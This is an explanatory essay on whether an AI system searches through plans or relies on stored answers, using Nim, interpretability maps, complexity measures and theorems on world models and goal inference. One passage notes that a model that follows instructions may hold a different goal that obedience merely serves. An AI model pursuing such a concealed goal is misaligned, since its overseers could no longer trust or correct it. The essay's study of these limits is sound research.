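Widening the two middle layers of the network from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 working circuits were found.

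Some of this ambiguity is harmless to a tester who only wants to know whether a system searches. Both formulas above calculate the answer directly, without comparing candidates. Explanations can differ about which neuron does what and still all describe a system that does not search. The ambiguity becomes a problem if some of the explanations that pass the test describe a search and others do not.

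### Any network and any algorithm

According to a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), this can happen if researchers put no limit on how they translate between a network and an algorithm. The translation uses a map, a reversible function that transforms the activations in each layer so that parts of the result stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers then swap those parts between runs, as in the exclusive-or test, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

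The theorem says that a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so the network never loses track of which input it received.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.
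- The network gives the right answers.

The map can be complicated enough to compute the algorithm itself. Each layer's activations still differ for every input, so the map can use them to compute whatever the algorithm would have computed by that point, even if the network never does. After an exchange, the map can translate the result into activations that lead to the required output.

Suppose a network plays Nim perfectly, meets the other conditions and is large enough to match the steps of both the search and the exclusive-or rule. One map would then show it running the search and another the rule. If every map is allowed, a tester who can see and alter every activation is no better able to tell which one the network runs than a tester who has only the complete list of 512 moves.

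Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that do not give the right answers. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name the recipient, "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names occur, then uses that order to pick the right one. Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random parameters.

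They followed one model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complex map matched it almost perfectly to the algorithm at every stage, even before training began. In the early stages, the match cannot reflect how the model solved the task, because the model could not yet solve it.

Even a tester who has all of a program's code may face a related problem. Cryptographers have designed obfuscation methods meant to scramble code so thoroughly that, given two equivalent programs of the same length, nobody could feasibly tell which one the scrambled code came from.

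### Narrowing the explanations

One reply is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can rotate the activations but cannot do complicated calculations on them. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the model with 410 million parameters, the match with the algorithm tracked the model's success at the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A tester would want this result, because the match then appears only when the model has learned to do something like the algorithm.

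It is hard to decide how simple the map must be. There is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the algorithm's variables in the first layers but were much less successful in the third. Nonlinear maps recovered them in every layer. The network may have stored the variables in a more complicated form in the third layer, or the nonlinear maps may have calculated the variables instead of reading them from the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simpler maps that match less well and more complex ones that match better.

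A tester can at least apply the same method to an untrained network, as Jenner and colleagues did with their probe. A large gap between the two results, such as 92 percent against 15 percent, indicates that most of the probe's success depends on what the network learned in training. The other experiments on Leela avoid the problem because they copy a single square's activations or delete one connection, and neither step needs a trained map. The theorem therefore does not undermine the finding that these parts affect Leela's choice, though researchers can still disagree about what the parts represent.

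Another reply is that an explanation should predict the effects of interventions beyond those used to find it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. However, checking a few new examples of the same kind is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' maps for random models still passed when tested on held-out examples.

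The new interventions should therefore differ in kind from those used to find the map. In the Nim position 5, 6, 7, for example, a tester might find a map by reversing the verdict on one winning move at a time, then test it by reversing two at once. If the program searches, reversing the verdicts on the winning moves in the first and second heaps should make it take four counters from the third. The tester can likewise predict that the program will make the remaining winning move in each of the 112 positions that have three. A map that merely fitted the single reversals might fail on the double ones.

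Testers can also combine internal evidence with a changed task. Cruz suggests checking whether Leela's look-ahead carries over to chess with slightly different rules. Good play under the new rules would not prove search, as the example of Nim with a limit of three counters showed. But if the same head carried information back from a future move that only the new rules allow, a stored pattern from ordinary chess would be a much less likely explanation.

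Some researchers would choose the explanation with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because several of their explanations were about equally simple, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once. Researchers have not yet agreed on standards for judging claims about a network's internal mechanisms, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework with five dimensions. Combining criteria reduces the number of surviving explanations but may still leave more than one.

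Méloux and colleagues also ask whether there needs to be only one explanation of a network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that correctly predicts what will happen when someone alters the network. If a tester wants to know whether a system will make new plans when its goal changes, two explanations that give the same correct answer for every change of goal are equally useful. If one predicts new plans and the other predicts old habits, the tester can change the goal inside the network and see which is right.

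## Whether the simplest explanation of the behavior is a search

Several explanations can remain after a tester inspects a system's internals, so the tester may want to choose the simplest. In one version of this idea, the tester accepts the shortest program that fits the record and expects that program to search, because a few lines of search can replace an entire table.

In Nim the prediction is wrong, because the exclusive-or rule, which does not search, is a shorter program than the search. Written compactly in Python, the rule takes about 120 characters and the search about 150. At six bits per character, that is roughly 730 and 920 bits, both much less than the 2,560 bits for the table's entries.

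The prediction looks better for chess, since nobody knows a formula for perfect play. A program that plays out every possible game needs little more than the rules, while a full table would be far longer. But a tester who relies on this has to assume that no short rule for perfect play remains undiscovered, and someone could have made the same case for Nim before Bouton published his proof in 1901.

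### The shortest description of a table

The usual way to make "simplest" precise is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : p prints x }.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call Kolmogorov complexity the most general formalization of Occam's razor they know of. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so in practice people find an upper bound by writing a program that prints the string.

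The Nim table is a string of 2,560 bits. A program can print it with a procedure for finding the move in one position, a loop that lists the positions in order, and the largest heap size. If the procedure is the search, then

K(table) ≤ length of search + length of loop + length of heap limit + a small constant.

In Python, the loop and the limit add about 50 characters, or 300 bits. The whole description takes about 1,220 bits with the search and 1,030 with the exclusive-or rule, both less than half the size of the table. With heaps of up to 1,023 counters, the table grows to about 13 billion bits, but only a few numbers in the program that prints it have to be larger.

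Whether the table is simple therefore depends on whether the tester measures its size on disk or the length of its shortest description. The file is enormous, though its shortest description is tiny, and a tester who knows the size of the system can rule the table out by counting entries. For a complete test, the record is the same list of positions and moves as the table, so the two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. That complexity is a property of the function, so it is the same whichever program produced the record.

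A tester could instead compare the lengths of whole programs. A fourth Nim program could use the search to fill in the table at startup and afterwards only look up answers. It would be a few hundred bits longer than the plain search, and the difference would hardly grow with heap size. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, as simplicity arguments often assume, this program is still far less probable than the plain search. But the difference in length comes mostly from the choice of language. In a language with a one-symbol command for working out all the answers in advance, the program would be only a few bits longer. Halving the probability for each extra bit would also favor the exclusive-or rule over the search by about 2¹⁹⁰ to 1.

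In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, one reader argued that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood agreed that if two programs match on every possible input, little of interest distinguishes them, but replied that a real table will usually lack entries for some inputs.

### Charging for time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time:

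Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : p prints x }.

Doubling the running time raises the complexity as much as adding one bit to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a measure that penalizes running time more heavily, by adding the time itself rather than its logarithm. Both measures are defined as the minimum over all programs, but the same sums can score individual programs.

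To choose a move from 7, 7, 7, the Nim search program tries the six smaller moves in the first heap before it reaches the first winning move, which is to take the whole heap. By then it has examined 16,921,728 positions, counting repeats. At one step per position, Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of that number, about 24, which raises the search's score from 920 to about 944. The exclusive-or rule needs a few dozen steps, and the table needs even fewer.

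| What counts | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Rule | Search | Table |
| Length plus logarithm of time | Rule | Search | Table |
| Length plus time | Rule | Table | Search |
| Time alone | Table | Rule | Search |

The third row changes if the search saves its result for each position. It then has to evaluate at most 512 positions, and if each takes one step, the search is again ahead of the table. But the saved results are themselves a table, which the search builds as it runs.

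Levin's measure can give too little weight to running time when applied to a real system. In ten-heap Nim, it adds only 100 bits for a search through all 2¹⁰⁰ positions, although the search would need trillions of years to return a move. A larger time penalty excludes that search, but it may also favor a stored answer over a calculation that a tester would have wanted to find.

Ranking explanations by running time alone puts the table first, because its entries have already been computed. Charles Bennett's "logical depth" measures the work of computing them. The depth of a string is the least time a program takes to print it, counting only programs within a fixed number of bits of the shortest one. A random string is complex but shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it at once. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to produce from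 it.

The Nim table is shallow because a short program based on the exclusive-or rule prints it in tens of thousands of steps. If nobody had discovered the rule, the shortest known program would use the search, and the table would look much deeper than it is. Bennett showed that a fast, simple process is very unlikely to turn shallow strings into deep ones. A deep table is therefore evidence that a long computation went into producing it, but not that using it takes any computation beyond lookup.

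### What training prefers

Nobody chose a neural network's algorithm by comparing program lengths, so these rankings matter only if training has a similar bias. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. It does not delete parameters, so the stored file stays the same size whatever the network learns. Any bias toward short programs would therefore have to appear as a bias toward behavior with a short description.

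Time also works somewhat differently here than in Levin's measure. The chess network Leela uses 15 layers for every position, easy or hard, so using all of them carries no penalty, but it cannot use a sixteenth. Layers do many calculations in parallel, but their fixed number still rules out long chains of dependent steps. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

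Papazov and colleagues' arithmetic experiments give some evidence about whether training favors shorter controllers. Training usually did not produce the faulty rules, whose controllers need more states than the correct ones. Speed cannot explain this, because a correct controller and its faulty counterpart take the same steps on every training example. A preference for fewer states would explain it, but so would a preference for treating every digit the same way. Neither controller searches, so the experiments do not show whether training would favor a search over a rule.

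Training can also fill a network with stored strings, as it did when Morris and colleagues measured how much networks can memorize. Their strings had no pattern, so there was no shorter rule to find. The look-ahead in Leela shows that training can produce something closer to search, at least in chess, where short rules for good play are hard to find.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a forum post from March 2026, offers what it calls an unpolished theory that gradient descent works against general algorithms. Evolution makes random changes and selects among them over whole lifetimes, so it can keep a change that helps only a little with any one task but helps with many. Gradient descent averages the changes that would most improve each training example, and the post argues that this favors narrow, local patterns. The arithmetic networks are a counterexample to any strong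 version of the theory, because they learned general rules by gradient descent. It could still be true that gradient descent makes general algorithms harder to find.

### Looking for the search in a table's past

A lookup table that plays well may contain no search, but something had to fill it in. Scott Garrabrant based a conjecture on this in August 2019, in the earliest post indexed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*. He conjectures that if a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in at least one of three places: the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to someone's attention. By an agent-like architecture he means, roughly, a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will reach the goal.

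The Nim table fits the second case if a programmer used the search to fill it in. The third case covers a program that prints every possible table. There are 22⁵¹², or about 10⁶⁸⁷, ways to fill in 512 entries, and one of them matches the search exactly. A programmer could write the printing program without knowing anything about Nim, but whoever picks out the right table has to be able to distinguish good play from bad.

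The programmer could also have filled in the table using the exclusive-or rule, without searching through moves. A defender of the conjecture would then have to look further back for a search, to how Bouton found the rule. A commenter raised a similar difficulty with the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and asked whether the wasp is an agent or only part of one that includes its ancestors. The commenter added that if "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, the conjecture is almost guaranteed to be true, which would also make it uninformative. Garrabrant answered that he does want his definition to include evolution, though evolution alone might not produce much more than behavior like the wasp's. In the post itself, he mostly doubts that anyone can define the terms so that the claim is both true and useful.

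Even if the conjecture is true, a tester could not use it to predict what the system will do next. If someone reverses the goal of Nim, a table whose entries came from a search will still give the old moves unless somebody runs the search again.

### Performance with a limit on length

In April 2024, Alex Altair and colleagues proposed a framework that leaves history aside and asks what a successful program must contain. They run each policy for t steps in every environment of some large class and give it an overall performance score. They then keep the policies that score at least r and are at most n bits long:

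POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which outgrow any fixed n if the test is long enough. If the limit is too tight, it also excludes the ideal agent.

The framework also needs a measure of structure, struct(π), which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a table. An ideal agent has a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of its values. If δ is the amount by which a policy falls short of ideal performance, the hoped-for theorem says that every remaining policy satisfies

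struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε shrinks toward zero as the test gets longer and the shortfall gets smaller.

Nim is a hard case for such a theorem because the exclusive-or rule plays perfectly and is shorter than the search. If the tester demands perfect play, lowering the limit from 1,000 bits to 800 excludes the search but keeps the rule. Any limit that admits the search therefore also admits a perfect player with little or no agent structure, and further testing cannot rule that player out. Altair and colleagues describe a similar policy, which solves every maze without loops by following the left wall. They want a class of environments too varied for such tricks, but they accept that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

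The measure of structure is still undefined, and Alex Flint's comment on johnswentworth's post suggests why it is hard to define. Flint describes a planner that starts with a rough plan and samples several possible models of the world. It scores how well each model fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly in whatever direction would improve it under that model, giving more weight to models that fit better. It then repeats this with new samples. He argues that it should end up with the same plan as an agent that first settles on its beliefs and then plans, though those beliefs would not be stored anywhere in its memory. The method generally takes more computation, and Flint says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modeling and planning separate. In that case, a preference for speed would favor the structure that Altair and colleagues are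 looking for.

The framework has not yet produced the theorem. Dovetail, the research group that Altair's project belongs to, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*. Its *Our research agenda* adds that problems of this kind lack well-defined criteria for success. In related work, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a theorem about recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices, but the theorem does not show that the agent searches.

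*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a partial result by replacing the limit on length with an environment that keeps growing. It sums a policy's chances of success over all starting points and goals, and measures how fast the total rises as the environment grows. A finite table with one default action for every input it doesn't list eventually does no better than the default alone. So a policy whose total grows faster than that of every default can't be such a table. If the policy runs on a machine with finitely many states, the machine must contain loops that lead to at least two different actions, because each of those actions has to be produced by infinitely many inputs.

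One example is Nim with a single heap and at most three counters taken per turn, against an opponent who plays perfectly and moves at random when every move loses. A player who always takes the same number of counters almost never wins from a large heap, so its total number of wins soon levels off. A machine that counts through the heap in a cycle of four states and takes the remainder wins from three-quarters of all heaps, however large they are. This machine has the loops that the theorem requires, but it does not search. The post acknowledges that such loops are a long way from agent structure.

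### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

Simplicity also fails at a related task, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. A reward function R assigns a score to each action in each state, and a "planner" p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. Three of the possible explanations are obviously unhelpful:

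- The planner ignores rewards and always produces π, and every reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and R gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.

Their proof compares the lengths of explanations. If a pair explains π, applying p to R gives π, so a description of the pair plus a short instruction also describes π. Each unhelpful pair can be built from π with another short instruction. In any reasonable language, therefore, the unhelpful pairs are at most a small constant longer than any other explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also produces the same behavior, and the description is nearly the same length. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who pursues a goal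 competently from one who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards.

They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the unhelpful ones because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include such details.

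Part of this carries over to search and tables. The first unhelpful pair is like a stored policy with no goal, and the second is like the program described earlier that searches for whatever a table contains. Their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a constant. But the proof uses the shortest description of π, which for Nim is at most about 730 bits even if the program stores 2,560. A tester who knows how much a system stores has information the proof does not use. A planner is also only a function from rewards to policies, so an algorithm that compares actions and one that uses a formula count as the same planner if they compute the same function.

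Penalizing running time does not make the simplicity argument work. The second pair seems slow because its planner has to run π again for each action it scores. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's code. If the code is "give 1 to whatever π does", the planner runs π once and returns the result. This makes the pair nearly as fast as π alone under both Levin's measure and the harsher one, but in that case the planner no longer searches, because it doesn't compare any actions.

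Unlike someone who only observes a system, a tester can sometimes give it a new goal. The Nim search would then change its moves, while a planner that ignores rewards would carry on as before. But the system's responses to every instruction form a larger policy, and the same proof applies to that policy. A model that follows instructions may have the goal it was given, or a different goal that following instructions happens to serve.

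Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that reading the algorithm could settle some of these cases. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she is trying to lose. They point out that this works only if the parts of the algorithm labeled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things.

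## Whether broad competence forces a system to store a model of its environment

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do and still cannot work out the person's goals. But a tester who sets a system's goals can learn from its choices what it knows about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can question it can calculate from its choices, to within a known error, what each action does in its environment. A search needs such information to predict the results of its candidate plans, but the theorem does not show that the agent searches.

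### The environment, the goals and the bound

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always observes its current state. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, whatever happened earlier. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

Nim fits this description with a few additions. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who picks every legal reply with equal probability. A state is the position the agent faces. An illegal move changes nothing, and when the table is empty, the agent's next action produces a random new position. If the agent faces 0, 0, 3 and takes one counter, the opponent is equally likely to take one or both of the remaining two, so the agent next faces 0, 0, 1 with probability one half.

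A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal names a state or an action and requires it now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also consist of several alternative lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The agent's policy is "goal-conditioned", meaning the agent's next action depends on both the goal and what has happened so far.

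Richens and colleagues measure the agent against the best possible policy. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success.

For example, if the best possible policy reaches a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must reach it at least 40 percent of the time. From the choices of any such agent that does not randomize, a tester can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

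|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 51, δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, this comes to √(0.5/40), or about 0.11.

### A choice that reveals a probability

To find out how often the opponent leaves the last counter, the tester gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to reach 0, 0, 3 and take one counter on 25 separate occasions, but they differ in the opening move and in what the opponent must do:

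- Open by taking one counter from the first heap, and then have the opponent leave a counter at most k times out of 25.
- Open by taking one counter from the second heap, and then have the opponent leave a counter more than k times out of 25.

Each of the 25 attempts counts as two sub-goals and the opening move as one more, so the depth is 51. The opening move only commits the agent to one alternative. It does not affect the agent's chances, because the agent can always reach 0, 0, 3 later. The tester asks about every k from 0 to 25 and needs to see only the opening move each time.

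When k is small, the second alternative is far more likely to succeed, and when k is large, the first is. Near the middle, the chances are:

| k | At most k times | More than k times | Opening that a failure rate of 0.2 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 34.5% | 65.5% | Second heap |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 13 | 65.5% | 34.5% | First heap |

The agent must therefore switch to the first heap at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, much closer to the true value of 0.5 than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's bound is looser because it comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality that covers every case. That inequality places the switch within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number of successes. The standard deviation here is 2.5, so the switch lies within about 2.8 of 12.5, and dividing 2.8 by 25 gives an error bound of 0.11.

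Because n − 1 is under the square root, halving the error bound requires an agent to handle goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best policy would still give an error of at most 0.11 if it did so for goals up to depth 401. The guarantee is weak for rare events, though. If P is 0.01, the original agent's error could be 0.022, more than twice the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

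Richens and colleagues also prove that depth is essential, because the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step provide no information about these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. Its choices show which action is best but not how good that action is. They are also consistent with an environment in which all actions have the same effect, because every choice would then be equally good. The probability of any particular transition in that environment could be anything from 0 to 1.

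A system with a narrow range of goals may also not need a world model. The better imitator that Akam and colleagues built for the two-step task could do without one because its only goal was to win rewards. The theorem does not apply to it, since nobody could give it other goals, such as reaching the blue screen at most 12 times out of 25.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Few real agents would meet the bound, because a single goal at which the agent always fails raises its failure rate to 1. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that did not meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it, and applied a simplified version of the method to them. At every amount of training, the agents always failed at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them.

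The method still recovered much of the environment. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of up to depth 10, 0.034 with depth 50 and 0.031 with depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error stayed at about 0.16 after depth 20, presumably because asking about deeper goals could not correct what the agents had wrong.

But each of these agents planned with an explicit world model. The experiment shows that a tester can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one and sometimes fails. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

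Cifuentes relaxes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent never randomizes. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its opening move could fail no more than half the time on every question above and reveal nothing, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. His bound is looser, at about 0.21 instead of 0.11 in the Nim example, and the tester has to repeat each question to see which opening the agent chooses more often.

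The second assumption is that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes shows that the result holds without it. Because there is no time limit, an agent that moves at random after its opening move will eventually complete its 25 attempts, and no other policy has a better chance of success. The agent only needs to know which alternative is more likely. The goals still refer to the actual states, so the agent can reach one without realizing it. Cifuentes points out that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It might also be false if the goals referred to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, an agent with such goals would not need to know its environment.

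He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 12 times out of 25" is a list of 16,777,216 alternatives, one for each qualifying sequence of successes and failures. A tester can instead offer two alternatives, such as having the opponent leave a counter r times in a row or take both counters s times in a row. The agent's choice shows whether Pʳ or (1 − P)ˢ is larger, and the tester can narrow down P by varying r and s.

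### A table that contains a world model

None of these results shows that the agent searches. A giant table indexed by history and goal could produce the same choices as a planner, and the tester would recover the same probabilities from it.

A small table is enough for the 26 Nim goals. After its opening move, the agent cannot influence how often the opponent leaves a counter. It only has to keep playing until 0, 0, 3 comes up, take one counter, and repeat. The original Nim table will do this if a programmer changes one of its 512 rows, the one for 0, 0, 3, to take one counter instead of three. The programmer then adds 26 entries for the opening moves, with "second heap" for k from 0 to 12 and "first heap" for k from 13 to 25.

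This table of 538 entries succeeds at all 26 goals as often as any policy can. The tester can find the probability they want at the point where the entries change from "second heap" to "first heap", but the table never compares two plans. A rule can replace the 26 entries by storing 0.5 and choosing the first heap whenever k is at least 0.5 times the number of attempts. It works for any number of attempts and does not search either.

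Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose. The method can also miss a world model that is there. An agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that it fails at many goals, so its choices may not reveal the model. Inspecting the agent's internals might still reveal it.

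A limit on size rules out the full table. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, even before counting states and actions. Compact rules like the one above would still fit. Together, the theorem and a size limit therefore support the claim that a broadly competent agent has stored information about its environment in compressed form. They do not show whether the agent searches through possible plans or applies rules to that information.

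### How a tester could know the failure rate

The theorem assumes a failure rate that holds for every goal up to depth n, and a tester would have to measure it. The proof uses only a small set of these goals, such as the 26 for one probability in Nim. Testing randomly chosen goals gives an average failure rate, and an agent with a good average may still fail badly at a few goals the tester never tried.

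Measuring the failure rate takes many trials even for one goal. At k = 12, the best possible chance of success is 50 percent, so a tester must check that the agent succeeds at least 40 percent of the time. Estimating the agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 384 trials of 25 attempts each. The tester also sees what the opponent does in each of those 9,600 attempts, and can use this to estimate the opponent's habit directly to within about one percentage point, whereas the theorem would give it only to within 11.

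The tester also has to know that the best possible chance is 50 percent, and this depends on the probability that the method is supposed to reveal. Richens and colleagues could calculate the best policy in their experiment because they had generated the environment themselves. Other testers might use an estimated model, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) bounds the resulting error. If Δ measures how far the estimated transition probabilities are from the true ones, a policy's chance of reaching a goal of depth n differs between the estimated model and the true environment by at most n × Δ. With n = 51 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.51, which is useless for a goal that the best policy reaches only half the time.

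A finite test also cannot show that an agent has failed at a goal with no deadline. An agent that has not reached the required position after a million moves may still reach it on the next one.

A tester who already knows the opponent's habits can draw a more modest conclusion without measuring a failure rate. If the agent switches openings at 12 or 13, its 26 answers contain roughly the right probability, however it produced them. It is still hard to know whether the agent would do equally well with other goals, as it is with any unfamiliar inputs.

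### Two models behind one record

Even a tester who recovers every transition probability exactly often cannot predict what the agent will do if its environment changes, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

To make the observer's task easier, the setup assumes that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of causes and effects predicts will bring the most utility, and that the observer knows what counts as utility. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer then has to predict the agent's choice after an intervention, an outside change that fixes some variable at a particular value.

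In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit all the earlier observations but give different chances of a good result once patients take the drug:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
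|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model prefers treatment 1 before the drug. With the drug, an agent with the first model still prefers treatment 1, but an agent with the second model switches to treatment 0.

Both models divide the patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Two types already have the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the record contains their responses at that level, and these are the same in both models. The other three types never had that blood pressure, so their responses at that level are missing from the record, and the models differ on them. In the first model, treatment 0 would help none of these three types at that level, while treatment 1 would help two. In the second, treatment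 0 would help all three and treatment 1 would help none.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice if the new value was common enough before the change. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Among all patients, 80 percent had this blood pressure and would recover with treatment 1, and 20 percent had it and would recover with treatment 0. Even if the remaining 10 percent all responded to treatment 0 and none to treatment 1, 80 percent of patients would recover with treatment 1 and only 30 percent with treatment 0. Treatment 1 is therefore better under every model that fits the record, so the observer can predict the choice. In the original example, only 40 percent of patients had the relevant blood pressure, too few to rule out either treatment.

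Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice from any record. The same is true if the agent pursues something other than the utility the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

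### Why the two results are compatible

Bellot, Richens and Everitt worked on both papers. The results do not conflict, because the first paper is about an agent that gets new goals in the same environment, while the second is about an agent that keeps its goal as the environment changes.

A tester could recover the same transition probabilities from both medical agents, because their models agree about what each treatment does before the second drug. These probabilities describe how often a certain blood pressure occurs together with recovery, but they do not determine what would happen if someone set the blood pressure from outside. Richens and colleagues point out that when any two variables change together, almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either one causing the other. An agent can therefore be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing which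 variable causes the other.

This would change if the agent could prescribe the second drug itself. The drug's effects would then be among the transition probabilities, and an agent competent at enough goals would have to know them. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, agents that stay competent under a wide range of outside changes must have learned the causal structure of their environment. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition. To keep control of an outcome when something disturbs its causes, an agent has to account for how the outcome depends on those causes, how they depend on their own causes, and so on.

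Either medical agent could choose by search, predicting the results of both treatments and picking the better one. So a tester who knew that an agent searches, knew its goal and had recovered its transition probabilities might still be unable to predict which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug.

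## Whether search and heuristics differ in kind or in degree

One program can use both search and stored answers, though the arguments so far mostly treat them as alternatives. Suppose the Nim programmer stores the 84 positions with at most six counters in total and lets the program search from all the others. When the search reaches a position with six counters or fewer, it reads the stored result instead of playing the game out. Each entry needs five bits for a move and a sixth to record whether the player to move wins, so the store takes 84 × 6 = 504 bits.

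The programmer can put the boundary anywhere from 0 to 21 counters. At 0, the store holds only the empty table, which the search already treats as lost, so the program is in effect the original search. At 10, the store holds half of the 512 positions. At 21, it holds all of them, and the program never searches. All 22 programs return the same moves, and there is no obvious point at which a search becomes a lookup table.

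### Trading memory for time

A single heap of 15 counters shows how much work a store can save. If the program stores the results for heaps of up to k counters, a heap of k + 1 takes k + 2 steps, one for the heap itself and one for each stored result. Each additional counter doubles the total, so a heap of 15 takes (k + 2) × 2^(14 − k) steps.

| Largest stored heap | Entries | Positions examined or looked up |
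|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 7 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 11 | 192 |
| 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 15 | 16 | 1 |

The search described earlier that saves its results starts with an empty store. After it has worked through all 512 positions, it can answer every question by lookup. Its code stays the same throughout, so whether it searches depends on which results it has already saved. Chess programs save results this way because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

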